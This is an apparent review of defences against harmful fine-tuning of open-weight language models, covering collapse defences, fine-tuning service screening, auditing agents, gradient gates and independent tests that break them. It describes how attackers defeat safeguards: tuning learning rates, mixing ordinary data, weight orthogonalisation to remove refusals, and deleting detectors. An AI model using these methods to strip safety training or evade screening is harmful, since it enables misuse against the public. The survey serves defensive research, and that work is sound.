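Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 and general ability stays above 30%. No attack in their main comparison on Llama 2 met both conditions, but some in their further tests did. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model reached 17.5 for harmfulness and kept 40.4% general ability, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reached 12.6 and kept 35.5%. A Llama 2 model whose defence used seven categories of harm reached 11.7 and kept nearly all its ability when the attacker trained it on the other seven at the lowest rate. These breaches are small, since the two Llama 3 models scored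 about 78 for harmfulness under the same attacks when undefended. But they show that a model can become somewhat harmful before it collapses.

The defended Llama 2 model learned harmless tasks about as well as the original. After fine-tuning, it scored 94.4% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews (94.0% for the original), 17.3% on school mathematics problems (18.8% for the original), and 51.8% on medical multiple-choice questions (51.2% for the original). Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 2,000 prompts that sounded sensitive but were harmless. This is a harder test, because such data may produce gradients closer to those of an attack. The model's general ability rose slightly, and the share of safe prompts it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%.

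Before any attack, SEAM reduced general ability more in some newer models. The Llama 3.1 model's score fell from 61.5% to 55.2%, while Llama 2's fell by less than one percentage point.

### CTRAP: training the model towards an error message

CTRAP uses a simulated attack, as TAR does, but trains the attacked model to break. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on harmful examples.
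2. Take one step along it on a copy of the model, which gives θ′ = θ − α∇L_harmful(θ).
3. Give the copy ordinary dialogue and measure how far it is from writing the word "error" at every position.
4. Change the original weights θ to bring the copy closer to that behaviour, while keeping the original model safe and useful.

The measure in the third step is the collapse loss:

L_collapse(θ′) = average of −log p(e | preceding text; θ′)

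Here e is the "error" token. The loss at a position is about 9.2 if the copy gives e a probability of 0.0001, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. A model can reach a very low collapse loss only by ignoring the text it is given, so the researchers expect this training to destroy its use of language. The full objective is L_align(θ) + λL_collapse(θ′), and they set both α and λ to 0.1.

In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tuned three models with LoRA on up to 500 harmful examples, going through them 20 times. The table gives the share of answers that a moderation model judged harmful after the largest attack.

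| Model | Ordinary safety training | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 65.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 36.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 52.6% | 30.7% |

The Llama 2 result suggests that larger attacks may be more effective, since the share rose from 2.7% with 300 harmful examples to 12.8% with 400. Harmless fine-tuning worked about as well as on models with ordinary safety training. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 93.7% compared with 93.0% on sentiment, 84.9% compared with 85.6% on sorting news articles, and 40.7% in both cases on mathematics.

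These figures show low harmfulness, but not how much ability the attacked models lost. The main evidence for collapse is a graph of the collapse loss and a set of sample answers in which the attacked model starts a sentence normally and then repeats "error" dozens of times. The graph is hard to interpret. According to the formula, the collapse loss should fall as the model collapses, yet the researchers describe it as rising sharply during harmful training and treat the rise as a sign that the defence is working. They may have plotted a different quantity, such as the ordinary loss on dialogue. Running a benchmark like MMLU after each attack would have shown how much ability the models lost.

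CTRAP was designed for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, where the company chooses the learning rate and the attacker only uploads data. The defence also depends on how well the single simulated step matches the real attack. In one test, reducing the step size α from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share of harmful answers from 2.2% to 12.2%.

### SDD: good answers to the wrong questions

SDD (Self-Degraded Defense) uses ordinary fine-tuning, with no simulated attack or special loss. Chen and colleagues trained the model on harmful requests paired with well-written answers about something else. One example pairs a request for help cyberbullying a child with a short passage about J. K. Rowling. They made 8,000 pairs covering 14 categories of harm. A program compared the meaning of each answer with its request, and the researchers replaced any answer that was too similar.

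Chen and colleagues reason that harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more likely by making the model's existing answers less likely. An ordinary chat model's existing answers are refusals, so the attack removes them. An SDD model instead answers with samples of good general writing, so the attack should damage its ability to write well.

This argument is incomplete because the attacker's answers are usually fluent too, so learning them need not make the model less fluent. Chen and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that harmful fine-tuning can lower general accuracy under some conditions. They do not prove that SDD creates those conditions in a language model, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

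Chen and colleagues attacked the chat version of Llama 2 with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. After the largest attack, 80% of the undefended model's answers received the highest possible score for harm, compared with none of the SDD model's. Because that measure ignores less extreme answers, the average scores on the full scale from 1 to 5 show a smaller gap. The SDD model averaged between 1.57 and 2.57 after the attacks, and the undefended model averaged between 3.58 and 4.54. Before any attack, the SDD model scored 2.14 and the undefended one 1.06, probably because the judge rates a clear refusal as less harmful than an irrelevant answer. They also made a version that states a refusal before changing the subject, and found that it resisted attacks about as well.

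| SDD applied to Llama 2 chat | MMLU | OpenBookQA (elementary science) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.4% | 33.4% |
| SDD, before fine-tuning | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| SDD, after harmless fine-tuning | 49.1% | 35.0% |
| SDD, after harmful fine-tuning | 29.3% | 13.8% |

Harmful fine-tuning greatly reduced the SDD model's scores, while harmless fine-tuning did no damage. But Chen and colleagues do not give the undefended model's scores after the same attack alongside these, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to SDD. Wang and colleagues included that comparison for SEAM, and their undefended model kept almost all its ability. Independent tests have since given much less favourable results for both CTRAP and SDD.

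### Is collapse a kind of detection?

In *CTRAP*, the defender shapes the weights so that moving them in certain directions damages the model, and a harmful update moves them in those directions. *CTRAP* describes this as a trap that stays dormant during harmless training and activates during an attack, which makes collapse sound like detection. But the model contains no component that switches on, and no separate test checks the data or the update against a threshold.

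Collapse is therefore not a form of detection in the sense used here. In SEAM, the damage from an update depends on its direction and size, and the property that causes the damage is spread through the model's layers, so an attacker has no separate detector to remove. For example, freezing the middle layers during an attack reduced the damage to SEAM's model but did not make the model harmful.

Collapse and detection defences both have to treat harmful and harmless training differently, so they can make similar mistakes. Collapse defences learn the difference from the defender's examples. If an honest user's data produced a gradient similar to that of the harmful examples, the model would lose ability even without a detector to raise a false alarm. Spectral deformation avoids this confusion only because it blocks honest users as well as attackers.

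### The case for collapse

The argument that an incapable model is of little use to a criminal is stronger if the attack damages many abilities at once. Hossain and colleagues found that tampering does tend to cause broad losses. When a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

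Wang and colleagues add that earlier defences leave the model trainable on harmful data, so an attacker can still succeed by using a higher learning rate or more examples. If harmful and useful training conflict, a stronger attack only makes the model collapse sooner. The long, slow attacks on SEAM support this argument, but only for one model and one dataset.

The argument is weaker for harms that require little skill. A model might lose its knowledge of chemistry and still be able to write abusive messages or a simple fraudulent email. Benchmarks of general knowledge are a poor measure of how well it can do such tasks. Wang and colleagues leave to future work attacks that train a model for one harmful task while preserving the abilities that task needs.

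### The case against collapse

Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed SEAM model by training it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, using harmless data, harmful data or a mixture. Its general ability rose from 24.5% to 25.8% at best, and they conclude that a full repair might cost as much as training a new model. However, an attacker can keep a copy of the original weights and so doesn't need to repair the collapsed model.

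Because the weights are open, an attacker can start again with many different settings, save a copy every few steps and keep the most harmful one that still works. Starting again does not defeat the defence by itself, since each new run faces the same conflict between harmful and useful training. But for a collapse defence to succeed, every copy the attacker could save has to be either harmless or useless. The partial breaches of SEAM on the Llama 3 models suggest that this is difficult to guarantee.

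Honest users whose data includes a few harmful examples could also end up with a ruined model. *CTRAP* reports that the trap also activates on mixed data, though more gradually, which gives this concern some support.

SEAM did better. When 20% of the training examples were harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 76.6, but the SEAM model's rose only to 9.5 and its general ability stayed at 50.8%. An honest user in this test would have ended up with a safe and usable model. This result is for one learning rate, and a higher one might have caused a collapse. Having the original download weakens the defence against attackers, but it also lets an honest user whose model collapses try again with cleaner data.

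An attacker may also be able to avoid the trained conflict by training on harmful and ordinary data together. In the two-weight example, the two gradients sum to (−1, 1), so a step at the same learning rate moves the weights by (0.01, −0.01) and lowers both losses by 0.01. Progress on harmful answers is 25 times slower than before, but the model's general ability improves too. Only exactly opposed gradients rule this out, and a model with billions of weights gives the attacker many more directions to try.

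Wang and colleagues tested such an attack by adding a loss on ordinary data, weighted up to 0.2, to the attacker's harmful loss. At the highest weight, the SEAM model's harmfulness was 9.4 and its general ability 44.6%, compared with 3.1 and 42.7% without the extra loss. SEAM still withstood the attack by their standard, but both numbers were better for the attacker. They also tested an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to undo the opposition between the gradients. Under this attack, the model collapsed at a lower learning rate than under the standard one.

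Attacks that involve no harmful training are more damaging. Weight orthogonalisation, for example, finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal and edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it. This attack doesn't follow the harmful gradient, so it doesn't trigger the collapse. It succeeded on 98% of harmful prompts against SEAM, compared with 99% against the undefended model. Wang and colleagues then trained the SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals, which reduced the success rate to 36%. This training strengthens the refusals themselves, so it adds a withstanding defence to a collapse defence.

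### Collapse compared with withstanding

The table sets out what withstanding and collapse defences should do if they work as designed.

| Who changes the model | Withstanding defence | Collapse defence |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with a small budget | The model stays safe and usable | The model stays safe or begins to lose ability |
| An attacker who keeps training | The model may eventually become harmful | The model loses its general ability |
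| An attacker who removes refusals without training | Depends on whether the defence covers such edits | The collapse is not triggered |
| An honest user with some harmful data | The model stays safe and usable | The model may lose ability |

If a model withstands an attack, the attacker still has a working model, which may already be closer to harmful, and can keep training it. A collapsed model is useless, so the attacker has to return to an earlier copy. Collapse therefore wastes more of a careless attacker's effort, but an attacker who saves copies regularly loses only the training steps since the last useful one.

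## Defences that detect the attack

How well a detection defence works depends largely on whose computer runs the detector. A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers can keep the detector out of their reach, but a detector that ships with open weights runs on the attacker's machine.

### Screening by fine-tuning services

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads training examples. The company trains a copy of its model on them and lets the customer use the result. The company can look for an attack in the data, during training and in the finished model.

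Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes automatic checks on the training data and the finished model. Before training, the Azure service scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, the service simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many of its answers are harmful. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers cannot change them.

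Because the company also runs the training, it can limit what the model learns from suspicious examples without rejecting the whole job. *Antibody* (2026) assumes that a customer's data may mix harmless and harmful examples, whether or not the customer intended this, and weakens the influence of the harmful examples' gradients. A simple way would be to multiply each example's gradient by a number between 0 and 1, close to 0 for suspicious examples.

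Screening can also stop honest customers. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) complained that Microsoft's service had rejected a training job because the data contained violent content, which the organisation needed to train a classifier. The organisation already had permission to change the filters on models it deployed, but the check on training data still applied. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a model that failed the company's safety tests even though an earlier job with the same data and settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this.

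### An automated auditor

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, combined checks on the data with tests of the model. Their auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that can read and summarise the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a set of 330 harmful prompts and write code. After investigating for about 20 turns, it gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. A company would reject any job that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

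The researchers audited eight attacks that basic content moderation of the data does not catch and five harmless jobs, 20 times each. With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor flagged the job in 56.2% of audits of malicious jobs and 1% of audits of harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, an auditor that could only read the training data detected 23.1%, and one that could only run the harmful prompts detected 19.4%. Some of the attacked models behave normally on standard prompts, so the auditor needs clues from the data to choose which prompts to try.

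The false-alarm rate comes from only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so 1% is a single audit. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that false alarm reduced the detection rate to 6.2%. Allowing 5% false alarms raised the detection rate only to 60.1%. Combining several audits gave steadier results. A final auditor that reviewed ten earlier audits detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same two tools.

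Some of the high scores for harmless fine-tuning jobs reflected real weaknesses in the models. For instance, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the auditor may correctly find damage in a model whose owner meant no harm. Egler and colleagues add that a strong auditor can jailbreak even a harmless model.

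False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 10 jobs in 1,000 were malicious, an auditor with these rates would catch about six of them and flag about ten honest customers. A company could reasonably send flagged jobs to a human reviewer, but banning every flagged customer would mostly punish honest ones. Egler and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers could still frequently evade this auditor. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so a newer model might do better.

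### Tests that look inside the model

A company with access to the model's internal activity can look for changes that do not yet show in its answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares this activity on 10 to 30 ordinary prompts before and after fine-tuning. A filter removes the part of the difference that reflects writing style, and the size of what remains is the score. When 1% of the training examples contained harmful medical advice, the score separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly. A method based on the models' answers detected no contamination until the share reached 7.5%.

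Parekh gives a false-alarm rate below 2.5%, but this follows from setting the threshold two standard deviations above the average score of clean models and assuming that clean scores follow a bell curve. The largest model tested had about 2 billion parameters, and the main experiments used one with 0.5 billion. Parekh estimates that the lowest level of contamination the method could detect was about 0.3% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and about 4.5% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so it may not work as well on the much larger models that companies sell.

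*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains a model to report what it has learned. The researchers tested it on nine models that had learned a hidden harmful behaviour. On average, one of its five best guesses was correct 57.8% of the time. This figure measures how well the method identifies a behaviour that is known to be there, so it can't be compared directly with the auditor's detection rate.

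A detector can also run while people use the finished model. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and find the main directions of change. They then monitor the model's activity along those directions and flag anything outside the normal range. In tests on models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch off refusals, the method flagged 93% to 100% of uses of the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

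This method works on open-weight models, but it protects people who download a model that someone else has fine-tuned. They want to know whether the model has a backdoor, so they have good reason to leave the detector running. Someone who fine-tunes a model for their own harmful purposes would not run it.

A fine-tuning service can screen only the models that people fine-tune through it. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. Customers who still want a specialised model will need an alternative, such as fine-tuning an open-weight model themselves.

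### A gate inside the model

The gate that Huang and colleagues propose in *Gradient Immunity* is a detector that ships with the weights. For each training example, it computes

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the model's internal representation of the example after the last main layer, and the double bars mean length. To build W, the developer records h for a set of harmful examples and finds the directions in which they have almost no component. Multiplying h by W keeps only the part that lies in those directions. The score is therefore close to 0 for text that resembles the harmful examples and usually higher for other text.

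Suppose h had only three numbers and the third was always 0 for harmful examples. W would keep the third number and replace the first two with 0. For a harmful example with h = (3, 4, 0), h has length 5 and the score is 0/5, or 0. For a harmless example with h = (2, 2, 1), h has length 3 and the score is 1/3. A threshold of 0.1 would separate them.

During training, the gradient travels backwards from the model's output to its earlier layers. The gate sets the gradient to 0 for any example whose score is at or below the threshold, τ, so that example doesn't change the layers before the gate. The layer containing W also rescales the model's internal activity. A second layer, the inverse adapter, reverses this rescaling, so the released model gives practically the same answers as the original.

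Ideally, harmful examples would have no component in the chosen directions. Huang and colleagues found that no such directions remained once they used more than 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset. So they use the directions in which these examples have the smallest components, along with a threshold.

They tested the gate by fine-tuning the last five main layers of two models on about 100 harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, the share of safe examples that the gate let through.

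| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | After, without the gate | After, with the gate | Safe examples let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmfulBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmfulBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
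| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

With the gate, fine-tuning left the attack success rate unchanged in all six cases. But the developer's set of harmful examples covered the attacker's data, and the researchers had set the threshold to block every example in that set. Blocking every example keeps gradients from reaching the weights, so the model does not change. The experiment confirms that the gate blocks the data it was set to block, but it is a weak test of the defence against an attacker with different data.

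### Setting the threshold

The developer chooses τ by scoring known harmful examples. To block 95% of them, the developer sets τ to the score that 95% of them fall at or below. For the results in the table, Huang and colleagues blocked every harmful example, so τ was the highest score of any harmful example. A single unusually high-scoring example can therefore raise τ and block more honest training.

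On JailbreakBench and HarmfulBench, one threshold blocked every harmful example and let every safe one through. On BeaverTails, the scores of safe and harmful examples overlap, so blocking every harmful example also blocked 21% of the safe ones for Qwen and 31% for Llama. A lower threshold would let through more of the safe examples but also some harmful ones. Because the gate only removes gradients, an honest user might see no error message and end up with a model that had not learned from part of the data.

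Covering more harmful material increases the overlap with safe material. When the researchers set the Qwen gate to block 95% of harmful BeaverTails examples, a version built from about 200 harmful examples let through all the safe ones, but a version built from 500 let through only a little over 60% of them.

The threshold also stays fixed after release, while further training changes the representations it is applied to. Huang and colleagues tested this by training the Qwen model on data unlike the examples used to set the threshold. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the gate's behaviour hardly changed. At 0.00004, it still blocked every harmful example, but the share of safe examples it let through fell from 79% to 59%. At 0.0003, it soon stopped blocking anything.

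### Code on the attacker's machine

Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who remove the gate, arguing that removing it would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. But the gate and the inverse adapter together leave the model's answers almost unchanged, so the model works without them.

The general argument against detection in open-weight models has three premises and a conclusion:

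1. A detection defence needs a test, and a response that depends on the result.
2. When someone attacks an open-weight model, both run on the attacker's machine.
3. The attacker can inspect and change whatever runs on that machine.
4. The attacker can therefore disable the test or the response.

The first premise follows from what detection means, so the argument does not apply to collapse or withstanding defences.

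The second is true if the developer publishes the complete model. It is false for a fine-tuning service, and a developer could also make it false by keeping control of an essential part of the model.

The third premise is clearly true of ordinary software. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with blank ones. Henderson and colleagues note that users could remove it by deleting a few lines of code, and that someone posted a tutorial and promised it would take five seconds. A test inside the weights may be harder to find, but attackers can use the same tools as defenders. For example, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitoring method also partly restored hazardous knowledge that an unlearning method had suppressed.

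An attacker may be able to remove the test, but doing so would damage a model that needed the test to do useful work. Huang and colleagues suggest training a single block to replace both the inverse adapter and the main layer that follows it. This block would rely on the distorted activity that the gate produces, so deleting the gate alone would disrupt the rest of the model.

They describe this as a preliminary feasibility check, and the combined block does not yet reproduce the original computation across the full range of inputs. The design also needs a main layer after the gate, but in the main experiments the gate came after the last main layer. If the gate were moved earlier, the layers after it could still learn from harmful examples.

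Building protection into the useful computation is easier if the developer gives up the test. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) replaces some blocks throughout a model with deeper chains of thin layers that do the same job but take more resources to fine-tune. An attacker cannot simply delete these chains, because the model's answers depend on them. But all fine-tuning then takes more resources, including an honest user's. The paper also calls using optimisation to hide a defence in the weights "inherently self-defeating", because the attacker has the same gradient information as the defender.

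The argument therefore shows that an attacker can remove a detector, but not that doing so is always easy. If a developer managed to build a test into the model's useful computation, the test's strength would depend on the effort needed to separate or replace it, much as the strength of a defence that withstands attack depends on the effort needed to train past it. Huang and colleagues do not measure that effort for their gate.

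### Keys, encryption and secure hardware

Other proposals make the second premise false by withholding something the attacker needs, such as an authorisation key. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) encrypts every weight, so the model works correctly only with a secret key.

In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead remove a small set of influential weights and use them as the key. Without the key, an image classifier with 100 categories was right 1.02% of the time, about as often as guessing. Putting the weights back restored its accuracy. Later training can undo many locks of this kind. With earlier methods, people without the key could get up to 87% accuracy from an updated model. Wang, Ma and colleagues avoid this by limiting authorised updates to the key weights.

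Such a key controls who can use the model, but not what they do with it. An authorised user who unlocks the model on their own computer has all the weights and can fine-tune them on harmful data. The developer would have to vet every user and trust them not to share the key.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could keep the weights secret even from the person running the model. The answers would also be encrypted, so the key holder would have to decrypt each one and could refuse if a test found an attack. This would require far more computation than running the model normally, and users would depend on the key holder for every answer.

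Secure hardware offers similar control. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that hides code and data from the machine's owner. With attestation, the chip produces a signed record of the program it is running, and the developer's server releases the decryption key only to an approved program. That program could screen training data and test the result, as a fine-tuning service does. Wang, Ma and colleagues point out that an enclave cannot protect a working copy of the model once it leaves. They therefore keep the important weights inside, and they assume that nobody breaks the enclave itself.

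How open such a model remains depends on what its users can still do with it. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* lists the benefits of open weights: users can run the model on different hardware and software, inspect and audit it, reuse it as a starting point, and fine-tune it.

| Arrangement | What it requires | What users can do with the weights |
|---|---|---|
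| Protected gate | A gate that attackers cannot remove cheaply | Inspect and fine-tune most of them |
| Authorisation key | Vetted users who keep the key secret | Anything with the key, and very little without it |
| Encrypted computation | A key holder to decrypt every answer, and much more computation | Run the model without reading the weights |
| Enclave with attestation | Suitable chips, a trusted manufacturer and a server that releases keys | Run approved programs on approved chips |

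The protected gate keeps most of the benefits of open weights. A model with an authorisation key is open only to approved users. Encrypted computation and enclaves are more like a closed model that runs on the customer's hardware. With an enclave, a hospital could keep patients' data on its own machines, but an independent researcher could not examine the weights.

### Detection compared with withstanding

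A detector can fail all at once if an attacker removes the gate. The model then has only its ordinary safety training, and in the tests above, fine-tuning without the gate raised the attack success rate to as much as 78%. A defence designed to withstand the attack is part of the weights that the attacker is training, so it tends to weaken over many steps, though a well-chosen attack can weaken it quickly.

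While the gate stays in place, it can give stronger protection. In the same six tests, attacks succeeded 9% to 62% of the time on models defended with Booster and 1% to 7% of the time on models defended with the gate. The test conditions favoured the gate, because the attacker could not tamper with it and the developer had already seen the attacker's data.

The two kinds of defence also affect honest users differently. The gate did not reduce the models' accuracy on ordinary questions, which was 66% for Qwen and 60% for Llama with or without the inverse adapter, so people who never fine-tune the model lose almost nothing. However, the gate may block harmless fine-tuning data that resembles harmful data. A defence that withstands the attack does not have to classify anyone's data, but it can make the model worse for everyone, as TAR did.

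Detection is better suited to preventing accidents, part of what Rosati, Zeng and colleagues call the safety regime. A hospital with a few harmful examples in its data would benefit from a gate that ignored them and would have no reason to remove the gate. But if the gate also blocked many of the hospital's medical notes, the staff would have good reason to try to bypass it.

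## How the defences have fared in independent tests

Researchers usually choose the attacks used to test their own defences. When other groups have repeated or extended those tests, the defences have mostly looked much weaker. According to Casper and colleagues, as cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside groups have found that the best methods resist several hundred.

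### Repeating the original attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested RepNoise and the biosecurity version of TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the defended models that the original researchers had published and mostly kept to the fine-tuning attacks that those researchers said the models could withstand.

Qi and colleagues first checked how much the results depended on chance. The original RepNoise code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order. They shuffled the examples, ran each attack five times and changed nothing else. The published results fell within the range of their results. But at the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2.

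Qi and colleagues found the same problem with TAR. They repeated three attacks from the TAR paper, which had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to about 45%. When they ran each attack five times, the most successful run of each raised accuracy above 60%. The Llama 3 model scored about 71% before TAR's training. These results fit the software error in the order of examples that Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected.

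The attacks on both defences also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced each original team's own training code with the standard code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and publishes tools for them. After the switch, RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended model.

When TAR did resist an attack, the loss had usually jumped during the first few training steps. The gradients were extremely large at that point, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates broke the model. A learning-rate schedule with a gentler start largely removed the jump, and the attack then consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. TAR's protection may therefore have depended on unstable early training, which people who fine-tune models routinely try to avoid.

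The first published TAR model still had much of the biosecurity knowledge it was supposed to have lost, and no fine-tuning was needed to show this. The model scored 24% on the biosecurity questions in their standard format, about the same as guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the answer from the model's full reply, accuracy rose above 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues released a second version after removing biology texts that had slipped into their harmless training data. This version no longer had the weakness, but it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

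Fine-tuning on harmless data largely undid both defences. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning a TAR model on text about knowledge the defence was meant to preserve largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. That text did not contain the hazardous information, so the model must have retained it through TAR's training.

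Qi and colleagues also found that TAR damaged general ability more than its paper had reported. The table compares the Llama 3 model with the second version of TAR, both before any attack.

| Test | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
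| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model lost about 11 points on MMLU, the TAR paper's main measure of general ability. It lost almost all of its score on school mathematics, because it often wrote nonsense when an answer needed more than a single letter. It also became more willing to answer general harmful requests, which the biosecurity training had not covered.

The original paper hid another weakness by averaging its results across attacks. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, the average covered 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence, so the average gave little weight to the most effective attack.

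### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested how defences hold up when the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six methods (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an unlearning method based on sharpness-aware minimisation) to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, for three passes through the data (3,375 steps). They did this at three learning rates, for 72 runs on defended models, and ran the same attacks on the undefended versions.

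At 21 points in each run, the test measured harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, using 1,000 prompts that the attacker had not trained on. It also measured general ability as average accuracy on 600 questions from four benchmarks. The attack was deliberately simple. Its method and data did not change, so any loss of protection had to come from the additional training.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

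The results varied more on the other models. The table shows four cases at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability at release | General ability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
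| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr was the clearest success, since harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defence had reduced the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. On Qwen3, VAA behaved more like a collapse defence, because the attacked model was about as accurate as random guessing on four-choice questions.

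CTRAP was designed to make the model collapse when attacked, yet on Zephyr the attacker ended up with a harmful model that had lost only about seven points of general ability. With Vaccine on Llama 2, the attack even improved the model's general ability, repairing some of the damage the defence had done.

Each run used a single random seed, and Qi and colleagues' results show how much the seed can matter. All the attacks used one dataset and one training objective. The researchers adapted the unlearning method from removing biosecurity knowledge to preventing harmful answers in general, so its results may not reflect how well it removes biosecurity knowledge. They also used the 600 general-ability questions to choose settings for some of the defences. They did not test RepNoise, TAR or SEAM. These limits make the exact figures uncertain, but 72 runs gave results in the same direction, which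 is hard to attribute to chance.

### Tuning the attack to each model

A defence can resist an attack at one learning rate and fail at another, so testing a single setting may reveal little. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues therefore carried out 7,560 runs, 40 for each pairing of a model with an attack. For each pairing, they kept the most harmful result among the runs that stayed within their 10% limit on capability loss.

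Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers of different defences had published, and the attacks broke all five. One used CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. Its average harmfulness score after malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's. After harmless fine-tuning it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, so CRL may help somewhat when fine-tuning weakens safety by accident.

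TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, the largest improvement among the five. However, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Around eight points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a prompt-based jailbreak. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, so an attacker would lose little by using either of those instead. An attack that altered internal representations while the model ran was much weaker on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

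Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models: Llama-3-8B, its instruction-trained version and Qwen3-8B. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the instruction-trained Llama and on Qwen. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on the instruction-trained Llama and had no effect on the other two models.

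Two more methods, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70. The limit on capability loss is a weak safeguard in such cases, because it compares the attacked model with the defended one, which the defence had already badly damaged.

SDD is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, but the search found settings that produced a harmful model that kept at least 90% of its general ability. This matters for collapse defences in general because the attacker could start again from the original weights and look for a run that avoided the collapse.

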